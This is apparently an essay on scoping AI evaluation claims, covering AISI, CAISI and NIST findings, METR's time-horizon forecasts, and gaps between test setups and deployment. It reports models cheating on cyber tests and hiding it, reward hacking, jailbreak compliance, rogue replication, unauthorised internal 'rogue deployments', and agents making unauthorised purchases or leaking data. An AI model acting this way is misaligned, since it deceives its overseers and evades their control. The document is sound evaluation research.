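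Results from still larger models are also mixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5, but the effect of the training method on one grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) covers three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model. All three reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

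The study most relevant to safety is by Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They measured how often 150 small models failed to refuse harmful requests and attributed 49% of the variance to the data recipe, 32% to the particular pre-training run and 19% to the post-training seed. The estimates are rough (the interval for the recipe runs from 12% to 70%), but about half the variance came from sources that a description of the recipe would not reveal.

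An evaluator of Tamarack 3 can ignore variation between training runs when describing the released weights, because those are the weights people use. The variation matters when a developer claims that a training method works, or retrains a model and expects the old result to hold. In those cases, the report could say, "One model trained this way refused 95% of the prompts. We do not know how much that rate would change in a second training run."

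### Generalising over questions and over models

Test questions are a sample too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this in February 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). The guidance distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark) from generalised accuracy (performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included).

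Suppose Tamarack 3 takes a 200-question benchmark many times and always gets the same 100 questions right and the other 100 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, with no uncertainty. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. If the questions are a random sample, the 95% interval for generalised accuracy runs from about 43% to 57%. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

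Keller and colleagues illustrate the method with 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They use a generalised linear mixed model, a kind of regression that can treat some of its terms as random draws from a population. A simple version is

log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *m*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly, *m*ᵢ is the model's ability and *b*ⱼ is the easiness of the question. The question terms are random effects, so the evaluator estimates how much questions vary and can draw conclusions about questions outside the benchmark. The regression needs more assumptions than a simple average, but when they hold it gives more precise estimates.

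This method supports generalising to new questions but not to new models, so results from 22 models may not hold for a 23rd. In its summary, NIST limits its finding to the models it tested, reporting that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly difficult "for the 22 tested LLMs".

To generalise over models, an evaluator would treat *m*ᵢ as a random effect too. The regression would then estimate how much models vary and give a range for an untested model from the same population. For example, AISI's cheating rates average 11.0%, and the 95% interval around that average depends on what the evaluator treats as the sample.

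| Treatment of the data | Question it answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,375 independent runs | What is the average for these five models? | 9.7% to 12.3% |
| Five models drawn at random | What is the average for the population? | 7.8% to 14.2% |
| Five models drawn at random | What rate would a sixth model have? | 3.2% to 18.8% |

The last two rows use only the five rates and assume that rates in the population follow a bell curve. They also have the same problem as convenience samples, since a regression can't correct for models that had no chance of selection.

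When only a few models are tested, the estimate of how much they vary is imprecise. On the same assumptions, the standard deviation among AISI's rates is 2.6 points, but its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 7.4. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a reanalysis that treats six tested models as a sample from a broader population, and warns of "substantial imprecision" in the estimate of how much models differ. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's judgements, covers 12 models from five providers. Differences between models explained only 2.6% of the variance, less than the 6.6% explained by differences between test items. Although the pattern was this consistent across models, the paper declines to extrapolate to untested model families.

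### How AISI words its claims

AISI's main finding on cheating, "Every model we have tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat", matches the sample exactly. The post's subtitle refers more broadly to cheating in "all of our capability evaluations", although the results all come from cyber tests. AISI's list of publications has the narrower and better-supported wording, "all of our cyber capability evaluations".

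AISI also found no clear sign that more capable models cheat more often, and inferred that training techniques substantially shape the behaviour. The finding fairly describes the five rates, but with five models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.88 would be statistically significant, so AISI could easily have missed a moderate relationship. AISI appropriately hedged its inference with "We think".

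Press headlines varied in how they scoped the finding. The Decoder's headline keeps the qualifier "tested by Britain's safety institute". Help Net Security's headline, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, has no such qualifier, though the article gives the number of models tested. The headline is a generic sentence, without "all", "most" or "some", so it could refer to any AI model.

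In the same month, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. AISI chose these two because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks when it was released. This is the right way to measure how far the best open-weight model trails the frontier, though it would be a bad way to estimate what a typical one can do. A claim about the best member of a class fails if the evaluator has overlooked a stronger one, so the report has to explain why that is unlikely.

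| Model | Lag on 70 narrow tasks | Result on a simulated attack on a company network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Level with Opus 4.5, released less than 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concluded that "recent open weight models" lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months. Both results for GLM-5.2 fit that range, but for V4-Pro only the result on narrow tasks does. Sonnet 4.5 was itself behind the frontier, so V4-Pro's lag on the simulated attack was more than 7 months. A claim that fits these results better would be "GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model we tested, trails the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on our cyber tests."

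AISI was careful about other limits. It warned readers not to draw conclusions about capabilities outside cyber, acknowledged that better elicitation might have raised the open-weight scores, and declined to predict whether later open-weight models would match the latest jumps at the frontier. The headline of The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* put the lag at "just four months", leaving out the models' names and the upper end of the range.

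### How CAISI words its claims about DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025, it tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four US models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models "lag behind U.S. models in performance, cost, security and adoption".

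The detailed finding on performance, that the best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, is narrower and well supported. The broader sentence suggests that any US model would beat any DeepSeek model, which is false even among the models tested. In scores CAISI published that December, DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 54.8% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while the US model gpt-oss solved 42.6%. On GPQA, a science test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 81.3% and the US model Opus 4 scored 78.8%.

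The three DeepSeek models also differed greatly on some tests. R1 solved 25.4% of the software tasks, less than half of V3.1's share, but all three scored between 87.5% and 89.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. It is therefore reasonable to generalize about "DeepSeek models" for some findings but not others, and readers need each model's scores to tell which.

CAISI's security finding is better matched to its sample. It reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, against 8% for the US reference models. The claim of weak security therefore covers the other two models as well, but not DeepSeek models outside the test.

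CAISI's cost finding did not hold for later models. CAISI based its claim that "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models" on one US model that cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best. In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. The original sentence would have stayed true if it had named the models and the date, as in "V3.1 cost more than GPT-5-mini in September 2025" (if GPT-5-mini was the US model).

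CAISI's claims about the best model in a class have also become more careful.

| Published | Wording | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking was "the most capable AI model" from a Chinese developer | All Chinese models, though the published capability scores cover only Kimi and three DeepSeek models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model "evaluated by CAISI to date" | The Chinese models that CAISI had tested |
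| July 2026 | At its release, GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" | All open-weight models, with the uncertainty stated |

The second and third wordings are both sound. "Evaluated by CAISI to date" limits the claim to the sample, while "probably" extends it to the class and indicates that the extension could be wrong. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) changes scope between sections. Its summary says the model appears potentially more robust against hijacking than "other evaluated PRC open-weight models". A later section says it is probably more robust than "other open weight models", which includes American and European models and models CAISI never tested.

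Estimates of the gap also depend on how the evaluator defines the class and the domain. CAISI placed V4 Pro about 8 months behind the US frontier across five domains, while AISI placed it 5 months behind on narrow cyber tasks. Both institutes matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to those of Opus 4.6. The claims "Chinese models are 8 months behind" and "open-weight models are 4 months behind" can therefore both be well supported and consistent with each other.

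### Why policy needs class claims

Policymakers often have to act on whole classes of models. California's SB 53 applies to every model above a compute threshold, and the US government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. Network defenders can't choose which model an attacker downloads, and AISI argues that the lag between closed and open-weight models gives them time to prepare. If evaluators avoid these difficulties by naming only the models they tested, officials will generalise themselves, usually with less knowledge of how the sample came about.

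Some claims about a class need no sample of models because they follow from what defines the class. CAISI states that the safeguards of open-weight models "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however robust they are. Anyone can modify published weights, so testing many more models would add little. But a claim that open-weight models, as released, refuse fewer dangerous requests does need a sample, because it depends on each developer's choices.

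Other useful claims need evidence from only one model. For example, the claim that at least one model anyone can download performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks remains true however other open-weight models perform. That may be all a company needs to know to decide whether to fix its known vulnerabilities this month.

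## Claims about models not yet built

Any claim about what Tamarack 4 will do is a forecast, because nobody can test the model before its developer has trained it. An evaluator who doubts the forecast can't yet check it, whereas they could check a claim about a class of existing models by testing another member of the class. A report can still include a forecast, as long as readers can tell which future models it covers, what it assumes and, later, whether it came true.

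In 2025, METR made two forecasts of this kind about OpenAI's models. The forecast in its August report on GPT-5 covered "incremental development" beyond that model, and the one in its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered the following six months. Those six months have passed, so readers can compare the second forecast with what happened.

METR had good reason to look ahead, because the two dangers it was concerned about can arise before a developer releases a model. The first is AI systems speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise setting off a rapid increase in capabilities. The second is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of humans, and evade shutdown. A test of the released model can't rule out either danger if the developer already uses a stronger model internally.

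### A forecast defined by capability

In the GPT-5 report, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose either risk. In November, METR restated its definition of "incremental" as a gain in capability no greater than the one between o3 and GPT-5, with no meaningful risk-relevant changes to the model's architecture or affordances (the tools and access it has).

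A reader has to measure a new model's capability to find out whether this forecast covers it, and that measurement makes the forecast unnecessary. The conclusion is also nearly true by definition, since it amounts to saying that models only somewhat stronger than GPT-5 will be only somewhat more dangerous. METR acknowledged the circularity in a footnote and said it would define future forecasts of this kind by inputs, such as calendar time or increases in computing power.

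The August forecast still implied that the danger lay more than one such step above GPT-5, which is a claim about the safety margin. Readers couldn't infer from it how soon OpenAI would take that step.

The size of the step also depends on the test. On the tasks METR used in 2025, o3 had a 50% time horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, about 1.5 times as long. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, on which the same two models had time horizons of 121 and 214 minutes, the second about 1.8 times as long. Another step of the same ratio would give a time horizon of about 3 hours 20 minutes on the old tasks and 6 hours 20 minutes on the new ones. A model with a time horizon of 5 hours could therefore fall outside the forecast or inside it, depending on which tasks the evaluator used.

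### A forecast defined by time and inputs

In November, METR forecast the result of six months of further development, assuming no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no especially large increase in computing power. The six-month limit is easy to check, but the other two conditions are less precise because METR didn't put a number on "exceptional" or "especially large".

Without numbers, the forecast's conditions can become circular again. If OpenAI had produced a model far above the forecast in February, a defender of the forecast could have argued there must have been a breakthrough. The condition on computing power is easy to tighten, for example to "no training run uses more than five times the compute of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max". The developer could check this, as could an auditor with access to its records. A breakthrough is harder to define in advance, because people usually recognise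 one by its results. An evaluator may have to leave breakthroughs as an open exception and say so.

### How METR projected 13 hours 25 minutes

The projection started from the measured 50% time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

METR first ran a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing data. In its time-horizon work, METR resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task (METR, 2026). For the projection, each resample produced a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over recent years.

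METR then moved the starting point back by 60 days, to allow for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally before the release. It chose the figure of 60 days before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. From there, it extended each redraw's growth rate into the future. If *H* is the horizon in a given redraw, *D* is the doubling time in days and *t* is the number of days since the release, the projected horizon is

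*H* × 2^((*t* + 60)/*D*)

Finally, for each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of all the projected horizons. A high percentile suits a claim that rules out a capability by some date, while a forecast that the capability will arrive by then would need a low one.

The result was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. A rough calculation of a figure that size starts from the 147 days between 19 November and mid-April, or 207 days with the 60-day shift.

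| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h 42 min (point estimate) | About 5 h 20 min | About 9 h |
| 5 h 50 min (top of the interval) | About 11 h 30 min | About 19 h |

METR's earlier work found the 7-month doubling time over the long run and the 4-month one more recently. METR's figure is lower than the 19 hours in the last cell, which combines the highest starting value with the faster growth rate. That combination is probably rare in the redraws, because a sample of tasks that makes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max look strong tends to make OpenAI's earlier models look strong too.

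METR did not treat 13 hours 25 minutes as its final limit. It judged that most reasonable ways of doing the extrapolation would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its working bound. The extra room was useful, because METR's own robustness checks change the starting point. If the projection grows in proportion to the starting point, they would have had these effects:

| Starting estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 50% time horizon | Projected upper bound |
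|---|---|---|
| As published | 2 h 42 min | 13 h 25 min |
| Without seven problematic tasks | 3 h 28 min | About 17 h |
| Counting reward hacks as successes | About 3 h 50 min | About 19 h |
| Both changes | About 5 h 15 min | About 26 h |

METR considered the last starting estimate, 5 hours 15 minutes, "far from concerning", which is fair for the model it tested. But projecting from that estimate takes the bound past 20 hours. The projection is a stress test rather than a better estimate, because METR had good grounds for scoring the reward hacks as failures. Still, it shows that evaluators should apply each robustness check to the forecast as well as to the current result.

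### From a time horizon to a judgement of risk

A bound of 20 hours can't show whether a model is dangerous until someone decides what level of capability would be dangerous. METR reasoned that an on-trend model would still fail more than half the time at software projects that take an expert over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash game by interacting with it. METR also expected the 80% time horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% time horizon.

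METR argued that a tenfold speed-up of AI research would require almost full automation of engineering, because checking AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time that writing it takes. It also argued that rogue replication would require much greater reliability, because the AI system would be operating against people trying to detect it. METR had found that agents did better on its software tasks than in messier real settings. It had seen agents make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine, even though they could solve hour-long programming problems.

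These arguments are plausible, but they are judgements, and the bootstrap does not account for their uncertainty. The 97.5th percentile therefore applies to the time horizon, assuming the trend continues, and does not mean that METR was 97.5% sure the risk was low.

### What METR took on trust

METR also relied on several statements from OpenAI. It reported that it had not independently verified them and assumed they were true.

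| What OpenAI told METR | Why METR needed it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | To trust the scores and the model's visible reasoning |
| The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend in effective training compute, and there was no particular reason to expect the reasoning traces to be harder to monitor than METR assumed | To rule out a large jump in the ability to sandbag or tamper with tests |
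| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | To check that METR had not missed something known inside the company |
| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and allowed it no security-critical role without some human oversight | To rule out unusually easy opportunities for sabotage |
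| Confidential information about the assumptions behind the projection | To support the 20-hour bound |

The first four rows describe one model and one company in November 2025. All four could have been true then but false by February, for instance if OpenAI had given a later model a larger role in its security work. The last row is the most relevant to the forecast, but readers can't assess it because the information is confidential.

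OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report. METR said that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

Publishing the list of statements was good practice. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the checklist as new in the GPT-5 evaluation, and warns that extending the approach would take considerable work as models rapidly became more capable. An evaluator could improve the checklist by asking the developer to reconfirm each statement on a fixed date, or to say when one stops being true.

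### How the forecast turned out for OpenAI's models

METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists three more OpenAI models added during the six months: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. METR also measured models from other companies, which the forecast did not cover.

| Model | Did the forecast cover it? | METR's 50% time horizon | Compared with 13 h 25 min |
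|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | Below 12 h | Below |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | About 6 h, or roughly 13 h with reward hacks | Below |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Possibly | 11.3 h, 71 h or over 270 h | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No (Anthropic) | 11 h 59 min | Slightly below |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | No (Anthropic) | Probably above 16 h | Probably above |

The first row is inferred from METR's description of Opus 4.6, on 20 March, as the model with the longest 50% time horizon. The two OpenAI models METR had added in February must therefore have had horizons below 11 hours 59 minutes. The April bound is a lenient test for those two models because METR's projected limit was lower for earlier dates.

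GPT-5.4 is the better test because METR added it on 10 April. METR's estimate for it, about 6 hours, is less than half the bound and falls between the 5 hours 20 minutes and 9 hours in the rough calculation above, so OpenAI's progress looks roughly on trend.

However, METR changed its measurements twice between the forecast and the April result. In January 2026, a new task suite raised its estimates for GPT-5 by 55% and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. In March, METR corrected a statistical error that had overstated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Applying both changes to the November bound gives a range of about 12 to 21 hours. GPT-5.4's 6-hour estimate is well below that range, but the 13-hour estimate that includes reward hacks falls within it.

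Rescaling the bound is a shortcut, and a projection made entirely with the new suite would probably have come out higher, because the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days on the new tasks instead of 109. An evaluator who plans to change its tests during a forecast period should run both the old and new versions on at least one model, and update the forecast before any new results arrive.

It is harder to say whether GPT-5.6 Sol falls within the forecast's six months. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Sol on 26 June, after the period had ended, but the forecast covered models OpenAI might have internally as well as those it released. Under METR's 60-day allowance, OpenAI could have had a model as capable as Sol by late April, within the period.

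The result depends on how METR treats cheating, which it detected more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Counting cheating attempts as failures gives 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and even the lowest estimate has an interval that extends well above the 20-hour bound.

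METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge Sol, but the judgement is not evidence that the trend held, because METR assumed that it did. OpenAI separately placed all three GPT-5.6 models below its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

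On balance, the forecast held for the OpenAI models that METR could measure well. One success is weak evidence for METR's method, because a method whose bounds held only 70% of the time would still probably pass a single test.

### Other developers' models

METR estimated growth from OpenAI's models and limited its conclusion to agents "developed by OpenAI". The Anthropic results show why that restriction mattered, but a reader could easily have concluded that AI takeover risk would stay very low until the spring of 2026, whichever company made the model.

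In February, two months early, Claude Opus 4.6 came within an hour and a half of the April bound of 13 hours 25 minutes. The choice of tasks alone often makes METR's estimates for such models uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the public tasks would lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. It is therefore unclear whether Opus 4.6 was above or below the bound.

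On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The timing suggests that the model's estimate was above 16 hours. If so, a forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes for all developers would probably have failed, although the higher end of the rescaled range would leave some doubt.

METR also could not have said with confidence whether any model had passed 20 hours. In November, it had combined the best result of any agent on each task to check how long a horizon its tasks could measure. This gave about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the problematic tasks. The January suite had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, up from 14, but METR had human completion times for only five of them. By February, METR (2026) called even the larger suite "nearly saturated".

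METR became less able to detect a failure of its forecast as the forecast came closer to failing. Before publishing a bound, an evaluator should check that its tests could show that a model had exceeded the bound. If they can't, the evaluator can build longer tasks during the forecast period or choose another sign that the forecast has failed, such as a model completing one of the projects that METR expected to remain mostly out of reach.

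### What STREAM requires

The STREAM reporting standard (McCaslin et al.) also requires developers to state in a model report how performance might improve over the next three to six months as people develop better elicitation techniques and tools, and what that would imply for the level of risk (criterion 6(iii)). Developers who will release the weights must also address the next 12 to 24 months.

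For full credit, the developer must briefly explain the prediction and say tentatively when a model in the same family might reach an important decision point, such as a risk threshold. The estimate can be a number of months or a qualitative statement that the next release may come close. McCaslin and colleagues argue that this gives others time to prepare, for example by tightening controls on laboratory supplies.

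The criterion covers two kinds of forecast that a report should keep separate. In the notation *p*(*w*, *s*), the minimum requirement is about a better setup *s* for existing weights *w*, and the requirement for full credit is about new weights. The first forecast can come true without any action by the developer, while the developer can delay the second by postponing a release.

The sample answer, for the invented model Apex 2.7, makes separate predictions for the current model and the next one. It predicts that users will raise the current model's performance on most chemical and biological tasks by a factor of about 1.3 within three to four months, and that the next model, due in early 2026, will reach 1.5 times the current level. It adds that either gain would, or probably would, trigger the company's "Elevated Concern" threshold, so the company applies stricter monitoring from the first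 day.

Neither factor refers to a named test, which is a weakness. On a benchmark where Apex scores 47.3%, as it does elsewhere in the standard's examples, the factors would mean scores of about 61% and 71%. On a benchmark where it already scores 80%, both would give scores above 100%. Readers could check a forecast such as "We expect users to reach 61% on this benchmark by April."

### How much a forecast can support

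The best argument for forecasting is the one METR began with, that the most serious risks may come from models a developer has not released. A time-horizon evaluation also takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's tracker, and publication can come much later, so even a report that only describes a past result may reach readers when a stronger model already exists.

However, a trend can change faster than an evaluator can revise a report. In November, METR had been making forward projections for only about eight months. In January, a lead author on the original time-horizon paper wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, compared with about 2.4 times under the long-run doubling time of seven months. The author also warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

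Experts' predictions have also become outdated quickly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a researcher who had joined METR reviewed forecasts for 2026 that she had made on 14 January. After about a month, she already felt her software engineering forecasts were "much too conservative".

A forecast of safety needs more support than a forecast of danger. If STREAM's hypothetical developer overestimates the danger from Apex, it will have monitored its users more closely than necessary for a few months, but if an evaluator wrongly says that the next six months are safe, people may put off precautions they needed. Reassurance about future models should therefore cover a short period and include a way to find out early if it is wrong. The developer will usually be the first to see a break in the trend, so the evaluator needs the developer's agreement to report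 one.

For Tamarack, suppose the evaluator measures a 50% time horizon of 3 hours in June, with an interval from 90 minutes to 6 hours. Starting from 6 hours and doubling every four months for eight months (six months plus two for unreleased models) gives 24 hours. The report could say:

> We expect every Tamarack model trained by 9 December 2026, including unreleased ones, to have a 50% time horizon below 24 hours on version 2 of our task suite. This assumes that no training run uses more than five times the compute of Tamarack 3. A breakthrough in training methods could also make the forecast wrong. The developer has agreed to tell us within seven days if a training run exceeds that limit, or if any internal model completes one of the three 30-hour projects in the appendix. We have not verified what the developer told us about its current internal models. The forecast does not cover other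 developers' models. We will publish the outcome in January 2027.

### What METR does now

In 2026, METR began to examine companies' internal models directly, which reduces the need to forecast their capabilities from released models. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its capabilities were improving. METR describes the exercise as "entity-based rather than model-specific" and designed it to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

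METR concluded that internal agents at the time could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. This fits the November forecast that OpenAI's agents would be unable to defend the resources they needed for rogue replication. But a small unauthorised deployment inside a company is a different danger, and the November report deliberately left sabotage at AI companies out of its main assessment. Its forecast could therefore be right about rogue replication even if the risk inside AI companies grew.

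METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that broad analysis and deep access let METR bound the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". For risks from misalignment, METR considers assessing a company periodically much more promising than assessing a single model at its release. The companies in the pilot could not veto the public report, but they could redact what they had shared, and they could withdraw silently until they approved the use of their non-public information. METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

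The new approach still includes a forecast, but a much looser one. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months" and gave no upper limit. Readers can therefore expect the finding to go out of date, but they can't tell how quickly. METR's website lists a second exercise for August to October 2026, so neither assessment window covers the more than four months between mid-March and August.

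METR also continues to report on single models, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its current proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, includes an analysis of how much AI automation is accelerating capability growth inside a company. This analysis would help with the largest weakness of the 2025 forecasts, because automated research is one way progress could depart from its past trend, and the first measurements of it would come from inside the company.

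The report on GPT-5.6 Sol takes another approach to future models by setting out in advance how to interpret evidence about them. Sol's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour were fairly overt, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models show much less of this behaviour, because they may have learned to evade detection. If a successor to Sol appears well behaved, an evaluator will therefore need evidence from inside OpenAI before treating the improvement as real.

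## From the test setup to a deployment

A claim about a model in use can be wrong even when the evaluator tested the right weights, because the product may run them in a different setup. In the notation *p*(*w*, *s*), *w* is the same but *s* is different. A company that gives its staff Tamarack 3 will add its own instructions and tools, may buy access from a host the evaluator never used, and will probably leave on the filters that the evaluator turned off.

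### Nine differences and their direction

| Difference | How it can move the result | Evidence that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Lower what an ordinary user can obtain; hide what the weights can do | Results with safeguards on and off, and serious attempts to get past them |
| System prompt | Safety instructions usually reduce bad behaviour; a customer's own prompt may increase it | A run with the product's actual prompt |
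| Tools | More tools usually raise capability and add ways to cause harm | New runs with any tool missing from the test |
| Scaffold | Either way, depending on the model and the task | Runs with the product's scaffold and with the strongest one available |
| Compute budget | More usually helps until performance levels off | Scores at several budgets |
| Routing between models | Lowers average capability if a weaker model answers some requests | A record of which model answered each request |
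| Numerical precision | Lower precision often costs a little accuracy and can change single answers | The same tests at the precision the host uses |
| Hosting provider | Either way, through settings or faults | A comparison of the host's outputs with the original weights |
| Users | Experts get more out of a model than novices; people also catch its mistakes | Trials with people like the intended users |

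Several differences between the test setup and a deployment can either raise or lower a score, so an evaluator can't adjust for them by subtracting a standard amount. For each difference, the evaluator should give evidence of its effect or state in the report that nobody has measured it.

### Why one setup can't support every claim

In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI divides most evaluation claims into three types and recommends a different setup for each. The last column here shows invented results for Tamarack's exploit test.

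| Type of claim | Setup it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability elicitation: what the model can do | The strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Tamarack 3 succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts |
| Comparison: which model does better | The same tasks, scoring and budget for each model, with scaffolds fixed in advance | Tamarack 3 succeeds in 6 of 10, Tamarack 2 in 4 of 10 |
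| Safeguard performance: how well the protections hold | A stated set of safeguards, against the strongest credible attack by a defined adversary | Testers obtain the exploit in 1 of 200 attempts |

The capability test has to prevent refusals and filters from affecting the results, so it provides no evidence about how well they work. The comparison is fair because the models share a scaffold, but that scaffold may lack a feature that Tamarack 3 needs. If the evaluator instead built the best scaffold for each model, any difference in results would be due to the model and scaffold together. OpenAI recommends labelling such a result as a comparison of systems.

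The safeguard result can't replace either of the others, because a low success rate could mean strong filters, weak testers or a weak model. To attack GPT-5.5's safeguards, AISI's experts built a custom harness that kept a successful bypass working over many turns. A single-prompt test would have supported only a claim about simpler attacks. But OpenAI warns that testers with far more resources than real attackers can make a risk look more likely or severe than it is.

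### Measured effects of scaffolds and budgets

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores on the standard harness. The 99.9% supports a claim about what Astra can do with OpenAI's features, but comparing it with another model's score on the standard harness would attribute to Astra's weights a gain that came from the harness.

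A developer's own scaffold doesn't always give a higher score than the evaluator's. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with METR's usual scaffold, but below one hour with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The second figure is preliminary, because METR could not run Codex on exactly the same tasks. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for slightly different ways of working than METR's tasks require.

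The longer estimate is better for claims about what the weights can do. A customer who wants to run Codex unattended on tasks like METR's should rely more on the shorter estimate, even though it is rough. OpenAI now asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex. That is a sensible minimum, but METR's result suggests that evaluators who run only that baseline would sometimes underestimate a model's time horizon by more than half.

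The effect of a single feature can also differ between tests. Compaction helped GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's cyber tests, but METR's simple scaffold with automatic compaction seemed to do worse than its usual scaffold. METR had spent much less time refining the compaction scaffold, so compaction itself may not have caused the worse result.

Token budgets also vary. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, but on AISI's simulated network attacks, models were still improving at 100 million. AISI has also found that raising the token limit changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve, so the budget affects claims about trends as well as single scores.

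An evaluator can show whether the token budget limited the score by plotting the score against tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the report should give the score as performance at that budget. The average cost per success is often more useful to readers than the success rate. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $1,000 on average, which many attackers could afford.

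### System prompts and the rest of the product

OpenAI has measured the effect of a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. It ran tests with and without the policy, placing models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. The tests counted harmful outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks.

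| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | With the policy, the default for users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |

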